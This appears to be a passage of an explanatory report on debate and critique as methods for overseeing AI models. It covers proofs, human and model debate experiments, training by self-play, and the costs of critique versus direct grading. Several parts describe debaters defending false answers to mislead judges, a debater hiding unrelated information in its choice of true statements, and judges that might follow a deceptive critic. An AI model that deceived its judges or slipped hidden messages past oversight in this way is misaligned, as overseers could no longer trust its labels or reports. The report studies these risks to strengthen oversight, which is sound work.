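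The chosen subclaim may itself need splitting. After d levels of splitting, a person judges the remaining subclaim. If the original answer is false, that subclaim is false with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Checking the whole tree would take q^d judgments. With q = 99 and ρ = 4, the numbers are as follows.

| Levels, d | ρ^d | q^d | Human judgments for a 95% chance of catching a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
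| 1 | 4 | 99 | 11 |
| 2 | 16 | 9,801 | 47 |
| 3 | 64 | 970,299 | 191 |

The last column comes from repeating the debate. With three levels, a single debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64, so r debates all miss it with probability at most (63/64)^r, which falls below 5% at r = 191. Each debate ends in one human judgment and requires Alice to answer 297 subclaims, 99 at each of the three levels.

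The protocol gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate does. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and each debater's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better as long as it treats human judgment as a black box, something one can consult but not look inside. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the subclaims at the bottom are all different, a checker with an error rate of at most ε needs at least

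m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

consultations of human judgment. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 5%, that is 58, against the protocol's 191. The bound counts consultations by Bob as well as by the judge, and Bob's can be a model's predictions of what a person would say. Doubly-efficient debate can therefore get by with one real human judgment on the same tree, but the debaters' work then grows as q^d. Bob could also rehearse the 191 debates against copies of Alice, using predicted judgments, and bring a person only a debate that seemed to expose a false subclaim. This would move nearly all the cost from people to models, provided the predictions were accurate.

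Much of the reduction in judge effort comes from redundancy in the evidence, and it doesn't always require a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single model. If the final answer stays the same when a fraction ε of the human judgments behind it are wrong, a number of spot checks roughly proportional to 1/ε is enough. The method needs a full specification of the computation in advance, while Li and colleagues let Alice choose the subclaims as the debate proceeds. If the answer depends on every judgment, a checker has to verify all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest making such tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, though this adds more human judgments.

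### From human judgments to human hours

The theorems count bits and judgments, which don't convert into reading time at a fixed rate. A judge who inspects 23 bits of a circuit needs no background, but a judge who rules on one paper in a literature may have to read it. If each of the 191 judgments takes one minute, a label takes over three hours and costs about $111 at the $35 an hour used in the earlier example. In that example, a person graded the whole clinic report directly in 20 minutes for $11.67. To match that, the 191 judgments would have to take about six seconds each.

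The theoretical saving is relative to an exhaustive check, which would take about 16,000 hours for the three-level tree at a minute per judgment. Direct grading takes far less time because the grader skips most of the possible checks, but the theorems don't cover its accuracy. Their support for debate is strongest where a correct verdict would otherwise require far more checking than anyone has time for.

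A developer could also run one debate per output and accept a noisy reward. With three levels, an honest Alice always wins and a dishonest one loses at least one debate in 64 on average. The individual labels would be poor, with a false positive rate of up to 98%. But the honest strategy earns more on average over many training episodes, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this reasoning to measure how much training is needed. If Bob picks subclaims blindly, it takes about q^d debates to expose a flaw, and a stable argument reduces this to the order of ρ^d.

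Even when the verdict is correct, the debaters can still choose which true statements the judge sees. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can use this choice to convey information unrelated to the question while still winning, and that the amount of such information can grow with the number of rounds. The label stays correct, but what the debater chose to show may influence how the same judge grades other outputs later.

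### Judges who make mistakes

The doubly-efficient protocol has a version for questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice reviews studies on caffeine and learning and excludes one as methodologically flawed. Alice must state what share of people would agree with the exclusion, say three quarters. If Bob disputes that figure, human raters judge the exclusion, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to the stated share.

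The protocol needs O(K²) human judgments, where K measures how sensitive the final result is to the human answers. If the probability of each answer changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result changes by at most K times that amount. If K stays fixed, the number of judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. However, the constants in the published proof give about 20 million samples for one disputed step at K = 1. Those constants serve only to make the proof work, and nobody would run the protocol with them. But an ordinary poll needs about 100 raters to estimate a share to within ten percentage points, so "a constant number of human judgments" can still mean a large panel for each label.

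This version allows for random disagreement among judges around a stable majority. It doesn't cover judges who are consistently wrong about some questions, which is more harmful in training than random error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that case open. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) assumes from the start that the human checker can make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both rates have to be measured for each application.

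Even small error rates matter when a label rests on many judgments. If judges err at random in 1% of cases and the developer rejects any answer that loses even one of its 191 debates, a correct answer would survive only about 15% of the time. The developer could instead count losses, since a correct answer would lose 1% of debates and a false one at least 2.5%. But telling these rates apart with 95% reliability takes roughly 760 debates, four times as many as with perfect judges.

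### Whether training finds the honest strategy

The results so far show that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but a model in training has to discover it from verdicts alone. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, where the debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides. In each round, the debaters get a new question, one of them, Alice, proposes an answer, and they debate it. They then see the verdict but never the true answer.

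One of their examples has two possible answers and two possible arguments. The strong argument always leads the judge to the truth, while the weak one lets Bob's reply determine the verdict. Alice picks an answer and an argument at random and switches only after losing. With probability 1/4, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. Bob could refute it, but the standard objective of minimizing worst-case losses gives Bob no reason to, because in the worst case Alice always has an unbeatable argument and Bob loses every round regardless of the reply. If Bob's replies happen to favour Alice, the wrong answer wins every round and Alice never abandons it. On average, the debaters are wrong in at least a quarter of rounds, even though the judge follows the rules perfectly.

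Counting only the losses that Bob could have avoided solves this example and limits the expected total number of mistakes to 1.5. But in another example, opposed debaters who use the improved objective can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues built both examples to prove that such failures are possible, so the examples don't show how often language models would fail this way.

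Wrong verdicts make learning harder still. If cooperating debaters would make at most ten mistakes before learning a task from a perfect judge, a judge who gets 100 rounds wrong can raise the worst case to the order of 1,000 mistakes, because the number of mistakes can grow with the product of the two numbers. A learner who is shown the answers directly, with 100 of them corrupted, can keep its mistakes much closer to 100. Lechner and colleagues conclude that even a small rate of wrong verdicts can cause a disproportionately high rate of wrong answers, which may never fall to the rate of wrong verdicts.

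## Debate experiments that hide the source text from the judge

The theorems assume debaters who find good moves and judges who rarely make mistakes. From 2022, researchers tried debate with people and models, often on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset by Pang and colleagues. Most of its texts are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, each with around 20 multiple-choice questions. Pang and colleagues gave some readers 45 seconds with a story and others as long as they liked. On the hard questions, which most of the 45-second readers got wrong, readers with no time limit were right 89% of the time.

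A debate experiment keeps two answers to each question, the correct one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting. Each debater can read the story and defends one answer. In the hidden-text design, the judge sees only the debate, including short quotes that software checks against the story. Because the stories are fiction, the judge starts close to chance (50%) and depends on the debaters. The judge's ignorance is artificial, however, because anyone reading 225 words a minute could finish the story in about 22 minutes.

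### Judges who could skim the story

The earliest of these experiments limited the judge's time with the story instead of hiding it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for assigned answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three quoted snippets. Crowdworkers, who alternated between three conditions, then judged each question with 90 seconds of access to the story.

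| What the judge had | Accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 69 s |
| Story and snippets | 73.3% | 54 s |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 71.7% | 57 s |

The times cover all the questions, but the accuracy figures cover about half of them, those whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers. The snippets made judges faster and more accurate, but the arguments improved neither their speed nor their accuracy.

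The writers spent about an hour on each story, writing about 14 arguments and earning about $25. Two opposing arguments therefore took about 8.5 minutes and cost about $3.60, while the judge's verdict cost about 44 cents. About a quarter of the judges who answered a survey had come to mistrust and ignore the arguments.

Neither writer had seen the other's argument, so Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate needed rebuttals. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), where new writers rebutted the existing arguments and judges had up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and snippets, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals. The differences were not statistically significant. The arguments still had no effect when the researchers changed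 the bonuses so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure.

In a pilot where judges couldn't see the story, the better half of them spent a median of 73 seconds on the opening arguments and 56 seconds on the rebuttals. Writing took much longer. Two rebuttals took about ten minutes to write, and all the writing for one debate took about 18 minutes, nearly as long as it takes to read the story.

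### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from their judges, who could question the debaters and ask for as many rounds as they wanted, though more rounds slightly lowered their score. Of the 19 participants, 12 belonged to New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Because the answer key is doubtful for some questions, Michael and colleagues put the highest accuracy anyone could expect at about 92.5%.

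Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. It also supplied less evidence, revealing 127 new characters of the story's text per debate round, compared with 362 in human debates.

Human debate succeeded here after failing in 2022, but the experiments differ in several ways. This time the judges could not skim the story, the debates were often longer, and the judges could ask questions. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who can skim a story may learn little more from the debaters. If so, debate may have helped the later judges because they had to rely on the debaters.

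The judge's reading time fell sharply. Sessions averaged about 1,000 words, including the judge's own messages, and take 4.4 minutes to read. Human debates revealed 3.5% of the story. Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds (2.7 to 4.0). Measured by amount of text, a debate was about 89% as long, because two debaters together wrote more per round than one consultant did. This estimate multiplies average rounds by average characters per round, which gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy.

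Counting the debaters' labour changes how debate compares with reading the story. Michael and colleagues give lengths for their sessions but not times, so the table below is a rough estimate. It assumes that two debaters read each story once and held an average of 2.9 debates on it, and that they wrote as fast as the writers in the one-turn experiment.

| Work for one question | Minutes |
|---|---|
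| Judge reads the session | 4.4 |
| Two debaters read the story, shared over 2.9 debates | 15.3 |
| Debaters write 3,560 characters | 19.0 |
| **Debate, total** | **38.7** |
| One person reads the story for a single question | 22.2 |
| One person reads the story, shared over 2.9 questions | 7.7 |

A human debate therefore took more work than reading the story, although the judge did little of it. The human debaters stood in for capable models, and with model debaters most of the 38.7 minutes of human work would be unnecessary. The last row would still matter, because a direct grader checking several answers against one document also needs to read it only once. At about five questions per story, the reader's time per question falls to the 4.4 minutes that a judge spends on each debate. The experiment ruled out this saving by letting each person judge only one question per story, so that nobody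 carried over knowledge of the plot.

A judge can also reach the right verdict but state a probability that makes a poor reward. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Human debates averaged only slightly better, at −0.89, because this score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The other three conditions averaged below −1.

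### Model debaters with human and model judges

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo for both debaters and gave them three rounds with strict word limits. A scorer that could not see the story chose the best of 16 drafts for each speech. Their results for people and for a GPT-4-Turbo judge were:

| What the judge had | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
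| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | at least 89% | 92.5% |

The 89% comes from the unhurried readers in the original dataset. Khan and colleagues treat it as a lower bound because they kept only questions that every unhurried reader answered correctly. The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 47 questions, and the unaided figure from a separate set of 24.

With human judges, debate cut the labor cost of a single question by more than half compared with reading the story, and accuracy was perhaps only slightly lower. The whole project took over 1,000 hours of annotator time for 6,476 judgments, or at least 9.3 minutes each. A person could read a 900-word transcript in four minutes, but the average covers all kinds of session, and judges also had to write an explanation and, in interactive sessions, question the debaters. At $35 an hour, a judgment cost about $5.40, while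 reading the story for a single question would cost about $13 before the reader began to weigh the answers. Asking three questions per story would cut the reading cost to about $4.30 each and remove most or all of the saving.

Judges who could question the debaters between rounds were exactly as accurate as judges who read a finished transcript, so a developer could generate debates in advance and avoid paying people to wait.

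Keeping only the verdicts in which human judges had at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. This filtering raises the price per retained label to about $8.30, and it discards what are presumably the harder questions, where good labels are most useful for training.

Pooling up to six judgments raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%, depending on how Khan and colleagues combined them. But each judge saw a newly generated debate, so six judgments took six debates and about 56 minutes of human time, two and a half times as long as reading the story once. The variety of the debates may have contributed as much to the gain as the number of judges.

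The model judge had far less to gain from debate. It was right 76% of the time after a debate and 92.5% of the time with the story, and the debate was also more expensive. The median story was about 7,000 tokens long, so a direct grader that answers twice, with the options swapped, reads 14,000 tokens of story. The debaters read about two million if each of the 288 drafts described earlier is a separate request. At the Sonnet prices used above, that reading costs about $4 for the debate and 3 cents for the direct grader. If the provider returns all the drafts for a speech from one request, the debaters read 42,000 tokens, which is still three times as much as the direct grader.

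Extra votes were a cheaper way to improve the model judge than extra speeches. The majority of three votes on the same transcript was about four percentage points more accurate than one vote, and more votes did not raise accuracy further. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate, and the accuracy of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo fell clearly after that. Khan and colleagues still used three rounds so that debaters could criticize each other's arguments and then defend their own.

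Their most encouraging result for training came from a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of sampling and revision. Debaters that won more often also led judges to more accurate verdicts when they debated copies of themselves. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, led judges to more mistakes. The debate result suggests that rewarding a debater for winning need not make labels worse. However, all the debaters had received training that favours honesty, and they tended to concede when defending a wrong answer. Careful prompts reduced these concessions, which would otherwise have inflated the judge's accuracy.

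### Training debaters through self-play

Unlike training on verdicts, choosing the best of 16 drafts makes a model more persuasive without changing the model. In Anthropic's debate update of autumn 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan described an early attempt at such training, which used reinforcement learning to train Claude in one-turn debates on QuALITY. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that this training did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy and that the work had no comparison condition without debate.

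Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, to debate before a GPT-4-Turbo judge. They had trained the judge on human verdicts to make it less inclined to agree with whoever was speaking. The debater first imitated existing debates and then argued against copies of itself. For each turn, it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and training favored the one that led to higher average judge confidence in that side at the end of the debate. The self-play never used the correct answers.

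On 433 new questions, the judge was about four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters trained only by imitation (p < 10⁻⁶). Training a consultant the same way made it more convincing but did not improve the judge's accuracy.

To see where debate's advantage came from, Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger versions of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores a separate case for each answer, and the researchers average the two scores. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's case. The accuracy figures below are averages over the stages of training.

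| Method | Speeches + verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 2 + 1 | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 4 + 2 | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 4 + 1 | 75% |
| Two-turn debate | 4 + 1 | 77% |

Debate led single consultancy by nine points. Seven of those points came from the judge hearing a case for both answers and comparing them side by side. The other two came from everything else, including the opponent's replies and any benefit of training against an opponent. One-turn debates, in which both sides speak at once and neither can reply, were as accurate as two-turn debates and need three model calls instead of five.

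Debate also did better than accepting the debater's own answer. When Arnesen and colleagues let the partly trained debater choose which answer to defend, it chose correctly 66% of the time, although they had never trained it to answer questions. On the questions the debater got wrong, the judge still reached the right verdict in 65.7% of debates.

Each practice debate branched into alternative versions and used nine speeches and four verdicts. Training ran for two rounds on 1,252 questions, with each question debated twice per round, so it took about 45,000 speeches and 20,000 verdicts in total. Training happens only once, so if the trained debater then produced 100,000 labels, it would add less than half a speech and about a fifth of a verdict to each.

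### Quotations and rebuttals

Quotations explain more of these results than rebuttals do. In the one-turn experiment of 2022, snippets improved judgments but arguments did not. Khan and colleagues found that their model judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. Of the 16 human judges who answered their survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Self-play training nearly doubled the quoted words in debaters' speeches, while trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

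The original argument for debate was that an opponent could expose a lie, and these experiments provide little evidence of that. They show that two opposed models can search a long document and bring a judge the passages that matter. A person with one question about one story spent about nine minutes judging instead of about 22 minutes reading. Debate should save more time on longer documents, provided a few quotations can still settle the question. It would also suit a judge who is not allowed to see the whole document, for instance because it is confidential.

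A developer who can give the document to the base grader does not need a debate as a substitute. The model judge was about 17 points more accurate with the story than with a debate, and cost less. People who had the story were at least as accurate as people who had a debate.

Before hiding the text from the judge, Khan and colleagues tried debate on ten benchmarks with GPT-4 in every role and nothing hidden. On nine of them, the judge was less accurate after a debate than GPT-4 was when it answered directly. GPT-4 debaters also failed to improve a weaker judge, Claude 2. Khan and colleagues concluded that, with models of that generation, debate helped only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues found the same contrast in 2024, with clear gains on hidden-text tasks and weaker results elsewhere.

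## Experiments with model judges that see the whole problem

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran debates on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. The experiments took about five million model calls. Each question had two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the debates, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On three tasks, the judge couldn't see the article that contained the answer. On five others, covering school mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, the judge had the same text as the debaters. The ninth task used images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read.

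| Type of task | Questions | Debate against consultancy | Debate against the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden article (3 tasks) | 384 | Debate better | Better than a judge without the article, except with Gemma 7B; worse than a judge with the article |
| Text, nothing hidden (5 tasks) | 640 | Debate better | Better with GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037); no clear difference with Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.10); worse with Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
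| Images and text (1 task) | 128 | Debate better | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

When judges see the whole problem, the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. Debate helped the mid-strength judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, only slightly or not at all.

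These debates probably used far more model calls than they needed. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote four drafts of a speech and the best was selected, so one verdict took 24 drafts, six selections and one judge call. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect from cutting three rounds to one, and no substantial loss from writing one draft instead of four. If making both cuts together is also harmless, a verdict needs three calls instead of 31, one for each debater's speech and one for the judge.

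They also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, often even though the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the opponent's case.

Debate looks better when the model chooses which answer to defend, as it would in training. In open consultancy, judges mostly agreed with the consultant whether or not it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Overall accuracy was about the same on tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, but training on the debate labels would reward fewer false answers.

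### From choosing an answer to grading one

A judge choosing between two answers knows that one is right, but a training label usually concerns a single output, which may be wrong with no correct alternative available. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested debates in which models wrote their own solutions to programming tasks and visual logic puzzles. Debate gave less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. Judges who saw only the solutions, without speeches, did as well or better in nearly every condition.

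The worst result came from debates between two GPT-5-mini models, each defending its own program. The judge, GPT-5-nano, accepted 90% of the wrong programs after a debate and 30% when it saw no speeches. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that two confident opponents lead the judge to assume one of them is right.

Another explanation is faulty ground truth. Elasky and colleagues later reviewed the original programming benchmark and flagged problems in 57% of its tasks, such as tests that contradicted the instructions. If a judge accepts a program that follows the instructions but fails a broken test, the judge is marked wrong. Elasky and colleagues now attribute the 90% to such mismatches rather than to debate itself.

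Their May 2026 study therefore used tasks with more reliable answers: 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a solver must infer a rule from examples and produce an exact grid. A strong model wrote an answer, and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. In a full debate, both copies then exchanged two rounds of speeches before a weaker judge from the same model family labelled the answer correct or incorrect. The judge saw the whole problem and answer.

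Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added three pairings on olympiad mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they updated in June. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight pairings. "Direct grading" is their openings-only consultancy. In the "one critique" condition, the judge also sees the critic's opening statement.

| Task | Answer and critique by | Judge | Direct grading | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
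|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
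| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On code and logic problems, full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points with the larger Qwen pairing, with Gemini and with Opus. The Qwen gain fell to 7 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. The other two pairings showed no significant difference, and the experiment was large enough that a gain of more than about five points is unlikely for either.

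One critique also improved on direct grading by 18.5 points for the larger Qwen pairing, 17.7 for Gemini and 14.0 for Opus, all statistically significant. The changes for gpt-oss (−1.6 points) and the smaller Qwen pairing (+2.3) were not significant.

In mathematics, judges scored higher with debate than with consultancy in all three pairings, but only the larger Qwen judge scored higher with debate than with direct grading. Consultancy lowered every judge's score to 7 to 11 points below direct grading, because a solver's one-sided defence led judges to accept wrong answers. With debate, gpt-oss scored about the same as with direct grading, and the smaller Qwen judge scored five points lower.

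### Which errors disappeared

Elasky and colleagues report that debate mainly reduces false positives. This is true compared with consultancy, where false positives fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. Compared with direct grading, the results for the three pairings that benefited on code and logic differ. Each cell in the table below gives false positives, then false negatives, as percentages of all verdicts.

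| Pairing | Direct grading | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen, code | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemini, logic | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 9.2 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Opus, logic | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 19.2 / 0.8 | 18.5 / 0.8 |

With the critique, Qwen accepted about 30% of wrong programs, down from about 65%. When grading alone, Opus 4.5 rejected a third of the correct grids, apparently because it struggled to solve the puzzles itself. The critique almost eliminated those rejections but raised the share of wrong grids that Opus accepted from about 41% to 49%.

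The Opus critique therefore removed 17 errors per 100 labels but made the most harmful kind more common. A developer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding flawed work might prefer the stricter direct grader, despite its lower macro-F1.

### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that distinguish the pairings that benefited from those that didn't. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. The table shows measures of both conditions for code and logic. The critic's macro-F1 is for its agree-or-disagree verdicts and is calculated from the error rates in the paper. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, first in direct grading and then with one critique.

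| Pairing | Judge alone | Critic alone | Judge with one critique | Judge checked the answer itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen, code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 94% → 97% |
| Gemini, logic | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 78% → 100% |
| Opus, logic | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 98% → 100% |
| gpt-oss, code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 67% → 16% |
| Smaller Qwen, code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 61% → 25% |

A critique worked as intended on one programming problem, which asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s, or a report that none exists. The submitted program rejected only cases where s was smaller than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critique, the Qwen judge traced the sample inputs, found no error and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge rederived it, tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the sum had to be at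 least 5, and rejected the program.

In a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0. The judge responded with a table of checks that included a special case for n = 0. The program contained no such case, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The evidence for the two conditions is weak. In both pairings that did not benefit, the critic had no real advantage and the judge stopped checking, so the experiment can't show which condition mattered. Claude Opus scored the judges' behaviour from the transcripts, and no person verified its scores.

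Even the successful judges may have followed the critic more than they checked it. The larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 on questions where the critic was right and 0.466 on questions where the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's better judgment, with the judge likely "just rubber stamping" it.

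If so, the critic's own verdict would make an equally good label. In the three pairings that benefited, the judge with one critique scored within about two points of the critic alone, so dropping the judge would save a model call with little loss of accuracy. A developer who doesn't trust the stronger model to grade needs a judge that often overrules the critic when it is wrong, and these experiments give little reason to be confident that the judge would.

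Grading directly with a stronger judge achieves much of the same gain as adding a critique. Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge on code with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that wrote the answers and critiques. The direct grading score rose from 0.661 to 0.801, a gain of 14.0 points, compared with the 18.5 points that a critique had added for the smaller judge. With a critique, the larger judge reached 0.847, almost the same score as the smaller judge with a critique.

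The benefit of a critique also depended on the judge's prompt. The original instructions told the judge to be sceptical and to construct its own failing examples, and the smaller Qwen judge sometimes invented bugs in correct programs. Removing those instructions raised that judge's direct-grading score to 0.746 at no cost and cut the benefit of a critique from 18.5 points to 10.1. The same change lowered gpt-oss's score by 6.9 points, so a developer would need to tune the direct grader's prompt for each model before measuring what a critique adds.

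The critics also made mistakes, mostly by approving wrong answers. They rejected correct answers in 1% to 2% of logic puzzles and 3% to 11% of programming problems. A false account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge that can't run the code.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions on a small labelled sample before paying for critiques. For a task such as the clinic report, experts would need to grade that sample carefully.

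### One critique or a full debate

Once the answer exists, direct grading takes one call and a critique with a verdict takes two. The full debate takes six: the critic's opening, four speeches and the verdict. In the three pairings that benefited on code and logic, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the four speeches on 94% to 99% of questions. Omitting the speeches cuts the calls from six to two without a measurable loss of accuracy.

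The savings in dollars are similar. These figures use the study's own prices and leave out the cost of producing the answer.

| Pairing | Direct grading | One critique | Full debate | Cost per error removed, critique | Cost per error removed, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen, code | $0.016 | $0.021 | $0.059 | $0.05 | $0.45 |
| Gemini, logic | $0.06 | $0.13 | $0.49 | $0.47 | $2.70 |
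| Opus, logic | $0.43 | $0.76 | $1.55 | $1.94 | $6.33 |

For Qwen, a critique raised the cost of a label by about a third and halved the error rate. The full debate cost nearly four times as much as direct grading and removed slightly fewer errors than the critique. For gpt-oss, neither method removed any errors.

With the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, the additional speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but the judge became no more accurate overall. All of these labels came from debates between models that were not trained to debate. Models with that training might learn to make better use of later rounds.

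Elasky and colleagues also tested whether debate helps simply because the judge receives more model output. They added a second consultant, which wrote and defended a separate answer, and reported that this "does not close the gap to debate". For the larger Qwen pairing, the second consultant raised macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717 (a reported difference of +0.021), which was not significant (p = 0.24) and still far below debate's 0.833. For the smaller pairing, it lowered macro-F1 from 0.694 to 0.638 (−0.056, p = 0.003).

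The control shows that more one-sided argument is a poor substitute for a critic. But it isn't closely matched to the critique condition, because the judge had to grade two answers instead of getting more help with one. Elasky and colleagues didn't run the control on the logic puzzles, and they didn't test spending the same money on repeated direct grades. So the comparison with direct grading shows that the critique improved the label, but not that it was the best use of the extra money.

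### The objection that this isn't debate

A commenter on the June post, whom its authors address as Julian, objected that the setup is "a scaffolded grader" and not an adversarial debate, because the critic is free to agree. He argued that research on overseeing stronger models should test the adversarial case, because otherwise it only compares ways of arranging calls to a grader.

Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format isn't adversarial. They chose it because a consultant who picks its own answer is a more realistic baseline, and because forcing the critic to disagree would make the comparison less fair. For training, they described a reward scheme in which the two models compete when they disagree, receive nothing when they agree on a correct answer, and both lose when they agree on a wrong one. They plan to train models with this scheme and in the strictly opposed format.

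A scaffolded grader is acceptable for a developer who needs accurate labels today, and the results hold whatever the method is called. The objection matters when applying the results to untrustworthy models. The critics here were instructed to collaborate and had no reason to mislead, and judges that mostly followed them might follow a deceptive critic just as readily. Another commenter noted that the critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors.

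Julian also questioned the use of macro-F1, which favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split between "correct" and "incorrect". Elasky and colleagues calculated that random judges with the same splits as the model judges would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy on the larger Qwen code pairing, so the difference in splits explains about one of the 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points for that pairing and by about 11 for Gemini and Opus.

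### Letting the stronger models settle it

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, went further and no longer had the models compete. Two strong models answer a question independently. If they disagree, they look for the crux, the specific premise or step that divides them, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or reach five turns, and a weaker judge reads the discussion and answers the question. In the comparison debates, both models had to defend their original answers to the end.

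The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at the start. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and dataset, and the lead was statistically significant in eight. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
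|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's original answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

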